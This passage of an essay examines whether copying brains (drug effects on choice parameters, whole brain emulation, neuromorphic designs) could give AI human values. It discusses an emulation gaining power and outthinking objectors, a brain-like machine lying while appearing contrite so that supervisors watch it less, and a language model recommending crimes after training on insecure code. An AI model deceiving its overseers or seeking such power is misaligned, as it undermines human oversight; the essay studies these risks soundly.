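This is closer to a change in values than anything that happened to the crabs. A man who starts betting on horses after taking an agonist can still function, but he is pursuing something new, perhaps with some skill. The neurologist Laura Boylan, who wrote an editorial about the study, notes that some patients may not consider the disorder a problem. If so, asking such a man what he cares about would not reveal that a drug had changed it.

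The effect of an agonist also depends on the brain it acts on. *Disordered gambling* describes work by Voon and colleagues in which agonists strengthened the brain's prediction-error signals for gains in Parkinson's patients who gambled or shopped compulsively, but had the opposite effect in other Parkinson's patients. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) found that even healthy volunteers made riskier choices in a lottery after taking the agonist pramipexole than after a placebo.

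### A drug as a change of settings

Agonists may work by changing a few parameters in the procedure by which people learn and choose. Zhuang, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model*, gave mice a mild form of Parkinson's disease by destroying some of their dopamine neurons. The mice could choose a small reward at once or a larger one after a delay of up to nine seconds. After a dose of pramipexole, they chose the larger reward less often at every delay. The drug did not change the choices of healthy mice. Zhuang and colleagues fitted each mouse's choices with the formula

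V = 100 × A / (1 + KD)

V is the percentage of trials in which the mouse chooses the larger reward, and D is the delay in seconds. A reflects how much the size of the reward matters to the mouse, and K reflects how much it minds waiting. Overall, the drug lowered A and raised K. The example below shows this effect with invented values.

| Delay | Without the drug (A = 0.9, K = 0.1) | With the drug (A = 0.7, K = 0.2) |
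|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 90% | 70% |
| 3 seconds | 69% | 44% |
| 6 seconds | 56% | 32% |
| 9 seconds | 47% | 25% |

Gambling might involve a different pair of parameters. According to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, earlier studies found that patients on medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication did the opposite. Consider a bet that wins 1 or loses 1.2 with equal chances. A learner who corrects its estimate by a fraction a of each pleasant surprise and a fraction b of each unpleasant one will come to value the bet at about

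(a − 1.2b) / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, this is −0.1, which is correct, and the learner should stop betting. If a is twice b, it is about 0.27, and the learner should keep betting even though it is losing money. A programmer could produce this behavior by changing one number.

Zhuang and colleagues found further evidence that the drug itself isn't essential. They made mice impulsive without it, either by exciting one group of neurons in the striatum or by inhibiting another. The impulsivity depended on the pattern of firing, which a simulation could in principle copy.

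The two-parameter formula still omits things the physical brain determines. The drug's effects on A and K varied from mouse to mouse. After the mice had gone 48 hours without it, A had returned to normal but K had not. The formula does not explain this. An engineer who copied the formula would also have to find out which events alter each parameter and how long the change lasts, probably by studying neurons.

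Even with the right formula, it would be unclear whether the mice wanted something different. A higher K could mean that they cared less about later rewards or that they had become worse at acting on what they cared about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first is a change in the reward function and the second a change in the planner, and the mice's choices alone don't show which one the drug caused. Either change could ruin a patient's finances or, in a machine, do serious harm.

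### Copying a whole brain

If so many details might matter, engineers could try to copy them all. Whole brain emulation means measuring one person's brain in enough detail to run a simulation that behaves as that brain would. It would require a map of the connections between neurons, measurements of the neurons' electrical and chemical properties, and equations for how they work together.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) recounts Daniel Eth's 2017 argument that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people copied are unusually moral. Emulation is attractive because the copy would have the person's values even if nobody understood them. Engineers would not have to define compassion or find the circuit behind it. They also wouldn't need to separate the person's reward function from their planner, because the emulation would contain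 both, along with the effects of their upbringing. No other proposal avoids so many of the problems of inferring values from behaviour.

As of late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated an emulation of a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Mineault and colleagues estimated that same year that detailed simulation was many years off.

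An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, made 100 models of the crustacean stomach circuit and randomly altered either the synapse strengths or the properties of the cells. Altering the cells disrupted the rhythm more in every model. If human brains are similar in this respect, a wiring diagram would omit some of the properties that matter most. The stomach circuit is a small pacemaker, though, and nobody knows whether the same holds for the circuits behind human motives.

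### Errors in the copy

Someone emulating a brain who could not measure every cell might fill the gaps with typical values from other brains. Marder describes a case where a similar approach failed. Researchers took 2,000 model neurons and selected 164 that each fired a single spike followed by a plateau. They then built a model neuron with the average properties of those 164. It fired three spikes per burst, unlike any of the 164.

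Such errors could be hard to notice. The emulation might talk like the woman, remember her childhood and return every simulated wallet, just as the crabs' circuits kept their rhythm at 11°C. Its testers wouldn't know which conditions would expose its errors, as heat exposed the differences between the crabs' circuits. They could look inside for whatever produces her concern for others, but that would require the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The designers would need the same understanding earlier, because no simulation includes every molecule and they would have to judge which details don't matter to her character.

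The emulation would be easier to test than a person because researchers could restart it from a saved copy. They could give it thousands of hard choices and compare its answers with the woman's. This should catch large errors, but it would compare their behaviour only in conditions that she could also experience.

### An ordinary person in extraordinary conditions

A perfect copy could still come to act differently from the original. Everitt and colleagues report that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, consider emulation less safe than its advocates suppose. One reason is that the emulation's surroundings and abilities would be very different from the person's. Mineault and colleagues similarly note that identical twins can lead very different lives despite their shared genes.

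Some differences would come from the body. If reward is partly a fall in bodily need, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an emulated person whose simulated body never ran short of anything would no longer find food and warmth rewarding. The designers would have to simulate hunger and tiredness or accept that they had changed the person's motivation, and either choice would make the person different from before.

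Speed could matter more. Bostrom has argued that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human. At that rate, an emulation would live through more than 2,700 years in a day. If a friend took one minute to answer a message, the emulation would wait almost two years for the reply. No one has seen what happens to a kind person's values after centuries with hardly any human company, so even an accurate copy of her brain would give us very little basis for predicting what the emulation would come to value. Developers could run the emulation at normal speed, but they would be under pressure to speed it up if competitors had faster machines.

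Power raises a similar doubt. The woman has returned wallets, but she has never been able to make copies of herself or outthink everyone who might object to her plans. Choosing an unusually moral person helps only if their moral qualities would survive in those circumstances, and people usually earn a reputation for morality when they have much less power. Mineault and colleagues add that even choosing someone like Gandhi as a template would raise difficult questions about identity and values.

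### The dispute over partial copies

Engineers are more likely to manage a partial copy first. They could borrow the brain's architecture without reproducing any particular brain, an approach called neuromorphic AGI. Jilk and colleagues argued in 2017 that such designs would be safer than unfamiliar ones. As Everitt and colleagues describe the argument, people already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. For example, parents and teachers have long experience with jealousy and boredom, but none with arbitrary reward functions.

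The argument assumes that the machine would have human drives. A partial copy of the brain might have human abilities without human restraint. Everitt and colleagues note that an inexact copy may lack whatever safeguards an exact one would inherit. This could happen if Byrnes is right that the learning system that makes people capable is separate from the innate system that makes them care. The similarity research also covers the cortex far better than the hypothalamus. Engineers who copied what neuroscientists understood best could therefore build a machine that learns like a human but has whatever rewards were convenient.

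Calling such a machine brain-like could give false comfort, because its supervisors might misjudge it by relying on their experience with people. They would expect a machine that speaks and reasons like a person to feel embarrassed when it lies, and they might watch it less closely when it seemed contrite.

Jilk and colleagues reply that it will probably be hard to prove anything about the safety of any AGI. Everitt and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether other methods will ever give guarantees that exceed our trust in an emulation or a neuromorphic machine. This is a fair answer to someone who demands proof only from brain-like designs. But a difficulty that applies to every design is no reason to prefer a brain-like one, and the case for that preference still depends on copying the drives successfully.

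Everitt and colleagues also describe a more modest plan by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay. Because much of the neural circuitry behind human values is common to all mammals, a machine could take mammalian values as its initial assumption and learn the details from human behaviour. The plan uses neuroscience to supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed were missing, without requiring anyone to copy a brain. But mammals share aggression as well as parental care, so the designers would still have to choose among these drives.

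### Do values need a living body?

Some theorists would say that all these plans overlook the most important physical fact about the brain, that it belongs to a living thing. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves, a process he calls "autopoiesis", or self-production. On this view, things are good or bad for an animal because they help or threaten this process.

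An animal killed by natural selection can't learn from it, so Heylighen adopts the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that animals have internal substitutes for selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before any poison can harm it. Language models have no process of staying alive to protect, and their goals come from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they lack the drives assumed in scenarios where AI seeks to dominate or destroy humanity.

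The view is partly right. Pain and hunger matter to an animal in a way that a low score in a video game doesn't obviously matter to DQN. The view also explains why human motives are tied to the body's needs, and designers of emulations would have to take those needs seriously.

Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by Marr's levels and by how much each objection rules out. Their approach can also make the claim about values more precise. The weakest version is that computation alone is not enough, though a digital machine might still have whatever else is needed. A stronger version is that building such a machine would be very difficult, and the strongest is that it is impossible. Heylighen's argument from self-maintenance fits the weaker versions best, because a machine might one day find its own energy and repair its own parts.

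A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causal roles, would go further and deny that the machine needs to be at risk at all. In Heylighen's example, the bitter taste affects behavior by standing in for the danger, which suggests that an engineer could build the substitute without the danger. Simulated agents in homeostatic reinforcement learning already seek what keeps their variables near a set point. Someone who thinks a living body is necessary can answer that nothing is really at stake when a number in a program falls. But unless that difference affects what the agent does, the objection is only about whether the agent feels anything, which is a separate question.

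The example of patients on life support also helps the functionalist's case. Someone who depends on machines for breathing and feeding may care about her children as much as ever. She is still alive, so the example doesn't show that a lifeless thing could care, but it does suggest that the strength of a person's values doesn't depend on how much her body does to keep itself alive. Self-maintenance may explain how values first arose, even if an agent doesn't need to maintain itself to have them.

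Campero and colleagues note that a silicon duplicate of a human being that lived in air would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. This makes a working silicon metabolism look unlikely, but a computer could simulate a person without having a metabolism itself. Whether the simulated woman would care about the wallet's owner depends on what her caring consists of, and her metabolism may only have supplied the energy for it.

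Heylighen's view is less reassuring about safety than he suggests. The language model that recommended crimes after training on insecure code had no body to protect, so harmful behaviour doesn't require a will to live. And if machines did need to maintain themselves to have real values, developers who wanted those values would have to give machines needs of their own. Those needs would give the machines a reason to compete with people, which current language models, on his account, don't have.
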